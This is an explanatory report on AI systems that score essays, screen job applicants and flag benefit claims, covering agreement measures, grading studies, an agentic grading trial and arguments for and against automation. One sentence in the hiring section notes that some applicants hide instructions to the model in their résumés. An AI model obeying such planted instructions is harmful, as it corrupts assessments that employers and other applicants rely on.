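# AI agents that grade, screen and score people in routine administrative work

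## What judgments about people do AI agents make in office work?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps, such as opening files, applying a rubric and entering scores, with little supervision. Schools, employers and public agencies have begun to use agents, alongside older software, for office work that involves judging people, such as marking essays, sorting job applications and selecting benefit claims to check. Many of the results are consequential judgments, meaning scores, rankings, flags or decisions that affect a person's schooling, work, income or services.

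In New Jersey, a computer program scores the essays that children type in a state writing test. State officials quoted in GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* said the program alone had scored about 90% of essays the year before. For the new tests that the state introduced in spring 2026, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, assumed that people would score about a quarter of the responses. The program sends them the responses it marks as unusual or borderline.

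AI agents can also score job applicants. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had language models compare résumés with job descriptions and return results including a suitability score from 0 to 100. An employer can rank applicants by that score, and a recruiter may never open the lowest-ranked applications.

The third example is a benefit claim. A new claimant of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the estimate is high, DWP does not pay the advance until a caseworker has looked at the request. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, reports 1.4 million advances for 2024–25.

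### One application, step by step

The first judgment in hiring comes before anyone applies, when someone turns the job description into a list of required and preferred qualifications. In Roy and colleagues' study, which covered 14 roles, a language model did this and fifteen experts from the relevant fields reviewed the result. For a backend software engineer, the requirements included SQL, a language for querying databases, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was only preferred.

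At intake, the system collects an applicant's résumé and prepares the text for the model. The text includes evidence of what the applicant can do, but also the applicant's name, and some applicants hide instructions to the model in it. The employer has to decide which of these may affect the assessment. If the system drops a line while preparing the text, every later step runs without it.

The model next extracts evidence of each qualification from her résumé, which mentions that she "wrote SQL queries" for reports. A recruiter would use discretion to decide whether that meets the SQL requirement, and the model makes the same judgment when it labels the requirement present, absent or unclear.

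The agent then scores the applicant. Roy and colleagues tried six ways of asking for a judgment: a shortlist-or-reject answer, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a rubric with a label for each qualification, a comparison of two applicants, and a ranking of four. The choice of format determines how much anyone can check afterwards. With a rubric, a reviewer can see and correct the finding on each qualification, while a bare "reject" leaves those findings out.

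A numerical score still needs a cut score, the point on the scale where the outcome changes from rejection to shortlist. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues searched for the cut score that best reproduced the model's own shortlist-or-reject answers. The best cut score was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore amounts to a pass from the first two models and a fail from the other two. An employer that replaces its model and keeps the old cut score has changed its hiring standard, probably without meaning to. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, even the best cut score reproduced the shortlist-or-reject answers with only about 80% accuracy (weighting passes and rejections equally), which suggests that those models' scores and answers reflect slightly different standards.

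A recruiter may then sign off on the result, but in a survey that HR Dive reported, only 26% of companies required human oversight for every rejection. Even when a recruiter does sign off, the ranking has already influenced which applications she reads closely.

The last step is notifying the applicant, usually by email. The employer decides whether the notice mentions the model, the score or the qualification that the model failed to find. An applicant who learns only that she was unsuccessful cannot tell whether she was rejected because of the extraction, the scoring or the cut score, so she has little to challenge.

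The British benefit check follows much the same sequence as the hiring example, with some added safeguards. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, who is not told the score or that a model made the referral. Caseworkers also receive requests from a randomised control group, so a referral alone is weak evidence against anyone. The median delay for requests that staff went on to approve was one day. The caseworkers' decisions become training data for the model, which can then learn any errors they habitually make.

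### Fixed rules, scoring engines, model calls and agents

People often call all of these systems "AI", but they work differently and go wrong differently.

The simplest judgments apply fixed rules. MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to check unemployment claims, treated any discrepancy in the data as fraud, according to an advocacy group cited in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). It also averaged an applicant's whole income instead of using individual paychecks, which itself created discrepancies. If the agency discloses a rule like this, anyone can read it and object to it.

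A scoring engine is an older kind of program that predicts the score a human would give, after training on human-scored answers to one test question. According to the Ohio Department of Education, people score the whole pool of trial answers, then score 2,500 randomly selected answers a second time, with a third scorer resolving every discrepancy. The contractor trains the engine on 2,000 of those 2,500. The engine works only for the question it trained on. Gibson, in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, reported that New Hampshire had gone back to human scorers for a year because Cambium's engine had not been trained on a new batch of essay prompts. The British advances model is similar, except that it learns from the outcomes of past requests.

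A single model call needs no such preparation. A teacher or recruiter gives a general-purpose language model the text and some instructions, and it returns an answer. This is much more convenient, but it removes a check that the older method provided. New Hampshire's year of hand scoring produced a large set of human scores to compare the engine with. A teacher who sets a new essay question and has a model mark the answers the same day has no human scores to compare with the model's.

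An agent combines many such calls. It also chooses its own steps, reads unstructured files such as letters and scanned forms, and acts on its own scores, for instance by entering a grade or sending a rejection. Each of these involves small judgments that do not appear in the final score, such as whether to skip an attachment that will not open.

It is hard to say how many organisations already let agents judge people in this full sense. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but that figure covers every kind of work. The public-sector systems that come closest seem not to act alone. Michigan now has a case reader, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, to help staff go through food-aid files line by line. It flags discrepancies, and the state says eligibility staff remain responsible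 for all decisions. New Zealand's accident insurer, ACC, has a model that scans medical notes, correspondence and transcripts of calls with injured people to find claims that staff might suspend. Bradley (2026) reported in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* that staff had reviewed 2,117 claims flagged by the model between June and late November.

### Measuring whether a judgment is any good

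Agreement is how closely machine scores match human scores for the same work. Researchers often report it as quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Consistency is how closely a grader's scores match each other when it scores the same work more than once. A program that gives every essay a 3 is perfectly consistent, but its scores don't distinguish good essays from bad ones.

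Validity, whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, is the hardest of these to establish, because close agreement with human scorers does not guarantee it. Suppose hurried human scorers tend to reward long essays. An engine trained on their scores will reward length too, so it will agree with them closely while repeating their mistake. Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, an advocacy group, similarly worries that engines look for particular phrases or a standard number of sentences, and so mark down children who write in an unusual way.

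For flags, the main concern is the false positive, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraud. False positives are a bigger problem when the thing sought is rare, as Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told reporters in Michigan. If 20 claims in a hypothetical set of 1,000 are fraudulent, and a system catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones, it flags 67 people, of whom 49, or nearly three in four, are honest. Raising the cut score would spare some of the 49, but the system would miss more fraud.

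### How widely organisations use these systems

State testing is the most established use. Pearson, a testing company, names 13 American states that use automated scoring on their tests. New Hampshire, Ohio and Texas are not on that list but have also used it.

Individual teachers have been slower to adopt AI for grading. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% of 545 American teachers had used AI for their work, but only 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, or roughly one teacher in eleven. In Britain, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* put the use of AI for school reports at 39% by autumn 2025. Teachers who grade with AI mostly work out the rules themselves. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* found that 58% of 2,069 American teachers had received no guidance on using it for grading and feedback.

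Survey estimates of employers' AI use vary widely depending on who asks and how. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR staff in December 2025 and found that 39% said their HR function used AI, while 27% reported its use in recruiting. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé software, reports that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment and that 58% use it to screen résumés. Another survey, covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, found that 35% use it for screening or ranking. A manager who drafts a job advertisement with a chatbot counts as a user in polls like these, so the SHRM figures look like the safer guide to what organisations have adopted. They may still understate how many applicants encounter such systems, since the rate reaches 60% among the largest organisations.

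Nobody seems to have a full count of these tools in public agencies. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found 125 entries in the British government's public register of algorithmic tools. In October 2025 the National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was using one machine-learning model against fraud and error and testing four others. DWP said Danish authorities had around 100. A year later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial of a model that picks existing claims for review. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because a flag from the advances model leads to a caseworker's review.

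Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI to flag problems in cases under SNAP, the US food-aid programme, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. SNAP serves roughly 36 million people.

### The case for automation and the case against

The argument from cost starts with the expense of human checking. Between September 2024 and March 2025, a DWP contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 Universal Credit cases for about £42 million, or roughly £270 a case. The sums at stake are also large. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives estimated overpayments of £9.7 billion in 2025–26, or 6.0% of benefit spending outside the State Pension. Official mistakes account for about £1.0 billion of that and also left claimants and pensioners an estimated £1.2 billion short, so the manual process is not error-free either. David Knezek, chief operating officer of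 Michigan's health department, told state senators that staff could check only a relatively small number of food-aid cases by hand, whereas the new tool could scan every case before any money went out.

Speed can also benefit the people being judged. DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend an in-person appointment before it paid an advance, and the model is one of the controls that replaced this requirement.

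Pearson describes automated scoring as "as accurate as hand scoring, while being more consistent and efficient", and therefore fair to all students. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* likewise calls the state's mix of machine and human scoring accurate, reliable and fair. But Pearson sells the product, the agency was assessing its own programme, and human rescoring in Dallas raised many of the machine's scores. Employers have weaker evidence. In SHRM's survey, 87% of respondents said AI had made them more efficient, but half saw no improvement in their decisions, and 56% said they did not formally measure whether their AI investments had succeeded.

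Opponents mostly accept that the systems save time, but they object to who bears the mistakes. Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, fears that a student will fail a computer-graded test and only later learn of an error. He wants a person to reassess every failing test. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused by MiDAS, points out that benefit claimants have the least access to legal help and may struggle to meet tight deadlines for a challenge. Gilman complains that agencies roll out tools without adequate testing, which turns recipients into "guinea pigs". Agencies also can't always explain their own tools. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home-care hours, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff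 could explain how it worked.

Critics also doubt that the savings always justify the intrusion. DWP told Parliament that its advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that this raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. The department replies that the model finds fraud risk about three times as well as random selection. It also says that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud indirectly. Even if that is true, the indirect effect of all the controls cannot be credited to the model.

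The most serious objection, at least for benefits, is that agencies are trying to minimise an error rate that does not count the wrongful rejection of eligible applicants. Under the federal tax and spending law of 2025, most American states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs themselves. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, so states have a strong reason to buy tools that find errors. But a state could also lower its rate with a tool that holds everyone to the same strict standard and turns away people who qualify.

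## How closely do AI scores match those of human graders?

The simplest measures of agreement between an AI grader and human markers are the share of scores that match exactly and the share that fall within one point. Both can be high even when the AI barely distinguishes strong work from weak, because most students score near the middle of a short scale. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is meant to reveal when this happens.

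### Working out QWK

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, give the formula as:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

K is the number of possible scores. Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that received score i from the human and j from the machine, and Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if someone shuffled the machine's scores among the essays at random. The weight w is proportional to the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The factor (K − 1)² appears in both sums and cancels out.

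Suppose a human and a machine both score 100 essays, as follows:

| | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Machine gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 2 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Human gives 3 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Human gives 4 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The two agree exactly on 60 of the 100 essays and differ by one point on the other 40, so the observed disagreement is 40. After a random shuffle, we would expect 44 essays to differ by one point and 4 to differ by two, which gives 44 + (4 × 4) = 60. QWK is therefore 1 − 40/60, or 0.33. A machine that gave every essay a 3 would also agree exactly on 60% of essays and come within one point on 100%, but its QWK would be 0, because shuffling identical scores leaves the disagreement unchanged.

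QWK figures from different classes are hard to compare, because errors of a given size lower QWK more when a class's marks are bunched together than when they are spread out. Many studies also report a correlation, which measures whether two markers put essays in a similar order. A machine that marked every essay ten points too low could still have a perfect correlation with the human marks. The average gap in marks would reveal that problem, and it is probably the figure that matters most to a student.

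### A very wide range of results

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for 38 of the studies, with values from 0.00 to 0.97, and most studies reported values above 0.30. They recorded correlations for another 22 studies, many of them between 0.50 and 0.80. Many of the results were below a QWK of 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring.

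The reviewers did not calculate an average, which seems right because the studies reported their results so differently. Some gave only their best figure, so the published range may overstate how closely the models match human graders. Even within one study, QWK ran from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. The studies also tend to use older models, most often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and to cover language classes. Only seven of the 65 covered essays that test knowledge of a subject, as most university essays do.

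A second review, *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI*, covers 107 studies and reports more favorable results. Its preliminary finding is that language models given only a prompt are reaching parity with older neural networks trained for scoring. That would be convenient for teachers, but it would not show that the models match human graders.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, had six models from the GPT and Llama families score two sets of American school essays that two people had already scored. The human scorers' QWK with each other was 0.72 on both sets, while no model's QWK with either scorer was above 0.30. On a third set, by university students learning English, the best model reached 0.34. Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with one human scorer on the first set but a QWK of only 0.30, so it ranked the essays much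 better than it matched that scorer's marks.

Newer models did not reliably do better. Llama 4 agreed with people less than Llama 2 and Llama 3 did on the school essays, but it ranked first on the third set. The newest GPT model tested was GPT-5 mini, a small model, so these results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

Where the models disagreed with people, they tended to give higher scores to short, underdeveloped essays, often noting in their feedback that the essay had at least addressed the question. They gave lower scores than people to long, well-developed essays with small mistakes in spelling or grammar. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker could find, which the human scorers had evidently not penalized. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in 505 English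 essays by Chinese high-school students. The model's overall scores were highly consistent with the human ones, but it put more weight on grammar and vocabulary, while people tolerated minor errors and cared more about content and visual presentation.

The human graders may have been wrong in some of these cases. Their scores in the American sets rose steeply with essay length. If they were partly rewarding length for its own sake, a model's score of 3 for a short essay could be more accurate than their 2.

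### Three universities and three models

The study by Corsi and colleagues is the most thorough test so far on ordinary university work. They collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities, which staff had already marked for students' degrees. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark each assignment from 0 to 100. They gave the models no marked examples, and a lecturer using a chatbot probably wouldn't either.

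The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments. The versions combined three levels of detail about the marking criteria, three levels of information about the usual spread of grades, and three ways of arriving at a mark. For each model, they kept the version with the smallest errors and used it on the remaining 608 assignments at all three universities. They also combined the three models' marks in several ways. The last two columns below use an average that gives more weight to the more accurate models.

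| University | Assignments tested | Best QWK | Best rank correlation | Same degree class as human mark | Average gap in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 0.68 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 0.48 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 0.43 | 35% | 8.3 |

Cambridge and Nottingham had the same average gap between AI and human marks but very different QWKs, partly because Nottingham's marks were less spread out. GPT had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, where Claude had the highest.

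The models did much worse at Manchester Metropolitan, where the range of grades was widest. The paper's analysis attributes only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge to the mix of grades, although the University of Cambridge's announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, said the researchers suspected the range was the cause. Even among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the models were off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The rest of the difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. For example, Cambridge's assignments were all exam essays, while Manchester Metropolitan's were all coursework.

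A good result at one university is weak evidence that a system will work well at another. OpRaise, the project behind the study, advises universities to test any system on their own assignments before using it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The results from the three universities also cover only one subject, and the 761 assignments came from 125 volunteers, about six each, so they are less varied than their number might suggest.

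### How closely human markers agree with each other

Each assignment in the UK study had a single official mark, so the study can't show how closely a second human marker would have matched it. Corsi and colleagues cite older research instead. A 1997 study compared the marks two people gave the same work in a psychology degree. The correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units and was lower on optional units. A 1990 study of university exam answers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72.

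By that standard, the models' 0.68 at Cambridge is respectable, but their results at the other two universities are at or below the bottom of the human range. The comparison is rough, since the human figures are decades old and come from different essays. Still, a human mark is clearly an uncertain measurement. External exams in England commonly rely on one marker per essay, and *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) acknowledges the criticism that this can be unreliable.

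Human markers can disagree about the same essay, which limits how well any grader can score on these tests. If one marker gives an essay 62 and another would have given it 68, even an ideal machine will disagree with at least one of them. This is a reason not to expect a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) near 1, but repeatedly making the same kind of error is still a flaw in the machine.

### What happens near the boundary for a First

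In the UK study, the models' main error was to pull marks towards the middle of the scale. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. On average, the models gave 11.6 marks too many to assignments that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to those with a First (70 or more).

We can use the study's averages to estimate how this affects a student near 70. The models' combined mark averaged 60.9, about 2.5 below the human average of roughly 63.4, and it rose by 0.27 for each extra human mark. If a human gave one essay 68 and another 72, the models would be expected to give them about 62 and 63. The four-mark gap that put the essays in different degree classes shrinks to about one mark, and both fall in the class below a First. If we extend this trend line, the models' expected mark does not reach 70 until the human mark is about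 97. Individual essays scatter around the line, so some would still get Firsts, and the line combines data from three universities that differ from one another.

Some of this would happen with human markers too. An essay that got 72 from one marker is more likely than average to have had a generous marker, so a second human would tend to mark it lower. If the two markers' marks are equally spread out and have a correlation between 0.47 and 0.93, the second mark would average between 67 and 71. The models' 63 is lower than that. They were 2.5 marks too harsh overall, and correcting for this brings the 63 up to about 66, close to what we would expect from the least reliable pairs of human markers. But the models also use a narrower range of marks than people do, so fewer of their marks would land above 70 by luck. A student also cannot rely on other modules to make up for a low mark, because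 the models would tend to mark down strong work in those too.

A university might try to correct the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 marks to each of Claude's scores worked reasonably well, cutting its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 and raising its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.49, but it also magnified the errors, and the average error rose to 7.6. A university that looked only at QWK would therefore choose the second correction, even though it leaves marks further from the human ones on average.

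Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found even stronger compression. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 50 first-year bioscience essays chosen to cover a wide range of marks. The average overall AI marks were within about seven of the human average of 66, but marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. The researchers' statistical model predicts that the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one marked at 80. Showing the models some human marks, with or without the marker's comments, helped only a little.

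Both teams suggest explanations, but neither has established the cause. Kay and colleagues point to rubrics that separate the top grades with words like "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers may have learned to interpret through practice but a model may not have. The way researchers choose prompts could also contribute. Corsi and colleagues picked the prompts that produced the smallest squared errors, and giving scores near the middle can keep those errors small when the right score is uncertain. This can't fully explain the tendency, which also appears in studies that did not choose prompts this way.

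### Why a second model is a poor second opinion

Universities often have a second person mark work to guard against the first marker's mistakes, which helps if the two make different mistakes. In the UK study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks was never reliably better than using the best single model, but it meant the university didn't have to guess which model was best.

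Agreement between the models was not a sign of accuracy either. They agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks least well. Asking the same model again also did not help to identify errors. When the researchers had the models re-mark 165 assignments five times, Claude and Gemini gave almost identical marks each time, and GPT kept 87% of assignments in the same degree class throughout. The models' confidence ratings did not indicate which marks were wrong, which is a problem for any plan to have a person check only the uncertain ones.

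One thing the models seem to share is a tendency to give higher marks to certain kinds of writing. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Human marks were reliably related to five of them, and the models' combined marks to 20. Together with the student's university, these features accounted for 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% of the variation in human marks. Assignments with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, but sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with human marks.

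These figures probably overstate the contrast, because human marks contain more random variation and are therefore harder to predict. The pattern was also weaker at Nottingham, where only 14 of the 33 features were more strongly related to machine marks than to human marks. Even so, a student who writes plainly about a difficult idea has some reason to worry. The same preference could also disadvantage students from particular language backgrounds.

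### How much depends on the prompt

In the UK study, giving the models a full marking rubric helped none of them, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. Telling the models what share of students usually gets each class of degree helped Claude and Gemini but not GPT. Warning them about compression and telling them to use the whole scale improved none of them. No single prompt was best for all three models, and a prompt that did well at one university often did badly at another, though some of that may be chance because the samples at each university were small.

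A prompt can reduce accuracy much more than this. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied a computer-vision exam in which 570 students wrote code and two people graded every submission. The two graders' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 3 Flash came within 1.64 points of the two graders' average, the best result in the study.

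That comparison favours the machine, because averaging two graders removes some of their individual errors. The researchers also checked whether each model disagreed with the individual graders more than the graders disagreed with each other. On this test, Gemini 3 Flash still did better than a human grader, GPT-5.5 was about level, and Claude Opus 5 was worse. The average gap between two human graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, depending on which pair graded the student.

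The researchers then added three sentences to the start of the prompt that a demanding instructor might plausibly write. The sentences told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Of 17 open-weight models, which a university can download and run on its own computers, 14 then missed the human average by at least eight points. Three of these in effect stopped grading, with average scores between 0 and 0.56 out of 35. Larger models did little better. When the researchers tested the sentences separately on three models, the ban on partial credit alone made two of them stop grading; the word "harsh" was not the cause.

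The leading commercial models were also affected, but less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, from slightly below the gap between human graders to clearly above it. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same three sentences made ten of the open-weight models worse and seven better. Those seven had graded too generously under the neutral prompt, and the harsh wording happened to offset this. One commercial model, the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite, did very badly on this exam when the prompt asked for lenient grading. An instructor who adjusts the wording until the marks look right on one exam may therefore make them less accurate on the next.

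The researchers reduced the error by training five small open-weight models further on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams. On students the models had not seen, the average error fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points on the first exam, where the human graders differed by 2.83. On the second, it fell to between 3.29 and 3.53 points, where the human graders differed by 5.19. After this training, harsh instructions changed the error by no more than 0.32 points.

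This again requires a large set of human-graded answers, which was the main drawback of the older scoring engines. Models trained on one exam improved on the other, but on average their marks were still further from the human marks than the two graders' marks were from each other.

The models probably did so much better on these exams than on psychology essays because of the task, though the exact reason is unclear. The prompt included a model solution and the points for each part of each question, and people usually disagree less about whether code does what the question asked than about whether an essay is original. Both exams came from a single university. I expect the results to carry over to other structured, technical exams more readily than to essays, but the studies here have not tested that.

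### Asking which of two essays is better

The most favourable claims for AI marking of essays come from a different method, comparative judgement, in which a judge decides which of two pieces of writing is better without giving either a mark. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains that an algorithm then combines many such decisions, from many judges, into a scale that covers every piece.

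Comparative judgement has a good record with human judges. *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme. Some of that advantage comes from the number of judgements. An essay that ten people have compared with others gets far more scrutiny than one marked by a single examiner, and conventional marking would also be more reliable with several marks per essay.

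No More Marking, a company that runs these assessments for schools, now has AI make most of the comparisons. The company says people make 10% of the judgements, which is enough for them to see each essay twice and to check the AI. It estimates that teachers spend six minutes on 30 essays this way, compared with two hours using a rubric. It also reports that the AI's decisions match 82% to 83% of human decisions and that the AI is as precise as human judges.

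Random guessing would agree with half of all decisions, so the company's 82% is less impressive than it sounds. The UK study's rank correlations can be roughly converted into a comparable percentage by assuming that marks follow a bell curve. The best correlation at Cambridge, 0.68, means that the models and the human markers would put about 75% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order. At Manchester Metropolitan the figure would be about 65%, so the company's result is better than both.

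Comparison might suit a language model because the model never has to decide whether an essay deserves 63 or 72, so a reluctance to use the ends of the scale matters much less. But the essays may also have been easier to tell apart. Schoolchildren's writing probably varies more than the work of students on one psychology degree, and the agreement rate rises when more of the pairs contain one clearly better piece. The figures also come from the company that sells the service. To separate the effect of the method from that of the essays, someone would need to run AI comparisons on essays like those in the UK study, with several human judges for each pair.

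Combining thousands of AI decisions will average out random errors but not consistent ones. If the AI consistently prefers elaborate sentences, the final scale will contain that preference however many comparisons it makes. The 10% of comparisons made by humans could reveal the problem if somebody looks for it. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* says the company has found a few smaller disagreements in which it thinks the AI was wrong, and that it expects changes to the prompt to fix them. Each change would need testing on new essays, given how three sentences affected the computer-vision exam.

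A ranking also doesn't determine the cut score. To decide which essays pass or earn a First, a school has to place some work of known standard on the scale, and whoever chooses that work sets the boundary.

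## What changes when an agent grades a whole class?

In most of the grading studies so far, researchers sent a model one piece of work at a time and collected the marks themselves. An agent can handle those steps too. AlGhamdi (2026) tried this in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, using a real midterm exam from a computer graphics course that the author teaches at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia.

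Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that lets its Claude models open files and run commands. AlGhamdi gave it scans of 60 consenting students' papers, handwritten in a mix of Arabic and English, and three files containing the marking scheme, the grading rules and the format for the results. The agent graded one paper so that AlGhamdi could check the format, and AlGhamdi then used a single instruction to have it grade the rest. It divided the other 59 papers into batches of five or six and started ten sub-agents, which are separate copies of the model, to grade one batch each. Grading the whole class took about 45 minutes.

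The agent made some decisions that a head examiner would normally make. It chose how to split up the papers and gave each sub-agent a condensed version of the marking criteria along with the full files. At the end, it checked that no report was missing, that no score exceeded its maximum and that the totals added up. None of these checks would show whether the ten sub-agents had applied the same standard.

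### How closely the agent matched the instructor

AlGhamdi had already marked 35 of the papers by hand, without seeing the agent's grades. On 20 of them, the agent's totals correlated at 0.97 with the instructor's. The two sets of totals differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, and the agent's were higher by an average of 0.68 marks.

These figures make the agent look somewhat more accurate than it was, because AlGhamdi calculated them after comparing the two sets of grades and correcting apparent mistakes. The corrections changed seven of the agent's grades on individual questions and 11 of the instructor's, eight of them to match the agent's. Before the corrections, the agent was 1.13 marks too generous. On the other 15 hand-marked papers, where AlGhamdi corrected nothing, it was 1.18 marks too generous and the average gap was 1.45. A teacher who uses the agent without such a review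 can probably expect results closer to these uncorrected figures.

The agent graded those 15 papers again a week later, in a fresh session. Its scores were highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical scores both times). Each paper's two totals differed by 0.78 marks on average and by 2 at most, and no paper moved to a different grade. But the second set of totals was also too high, by 1.37 marks, so running the agent twice would not have exposed the problem.

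The results varied a lot by type of question:

| Question type | Same mark as the instructor | Same mark in both runs | Correct explanation of lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Short written answer | 65% | 77% | 93% |
| Drawing | 55% | 33% | 27% |
| Analysis | 62% | 82% | 99% |
| Evaluation | 59% | 83% | 100% |

The drawing question asked students to sketch what three graphics commands would produce from five points. It was worth three marks and the other questions one or less, so matching the instructor's mark exactly was harder. As a share of the marks available, the agent's average disagreement with the instructor was smaller on drawings (11%) than on short written answers (16%). The stronger evidence against the agent is that it gave the same drawing a different mark in 10 of 15 cases and correctly explained the lost marks in only 3 of 11.

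### Three recurring mistakes

Some of the agent's errors came from giving credit for vocabulary. One question asked what black and white mean in the greyscale images that control properties such as a surface's roughness. A student used the right words but only described what the images looked like, and the agent gave full marks where the instructor gave none. AlGhamdi found five cases like this on three papers.

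The agent also misread some crossed-out answers. One student circled the correct option, crossed it out and circled a wrong one, and still got the mark. The agent handled the same kind of correction properly on another question in the same paper, so a teacher could not fix the marks by assuming it always made this mistake.

When grading drawings, the agent seemed to give too much weight to other marks on the page. One student joined two points that should have stayed separate, but had also written "not stripes" next to the drawing. The agent gave full marks, apparently because of the note.

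### What one human grader cannot show

AlGhamdi wrote the exam, was the only human grader and judged whether the agent's feedback was accurate. The study therefore can't show whether the agent was too generous or the instructor was a little strict. AlGhamdi raised eight grades on review, which suggests that the original human marks contained mistakes too, although knowing the agent's grades may have influenced those changes.

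The study also doesn't show how far apart two human graders would have been. For a rough comparison, Habibullah and colleagues studied a computer-vision exam whose two graders differed by an average of about 7% of the available marks. The agent's average gap was 4% on the corrected papers and 7% on the uncorrected ones. That is a good result if it holds up elsewhere, but it comes from a few dozen papers in one course.

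### A small average error near a grade boundary

The exam required 10 marks for a pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A. Suppose the agent's total minus the instructor's follows a bell curve with the average and standard deviation that AlGhamdi reports, both 0.68. A student the instructor gives 9.5, a fail, then has about a 60% chance of passing. A student the instructor gives 10, a bare pass, has about a one in six chance of failing. An average error below one mark can therefore change the outcome for a large share of the students near a boundary, though it rarely affects anyone else.

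A generous error can also be unfair to students the agent did not grade. AlGhamdi marked 16 papers by hand because the students who wrote them had declined AI grading or had not returned the consent form. Those students faced a slightly stricter standard than their classmates, unless the instructor's later review removed the difference.

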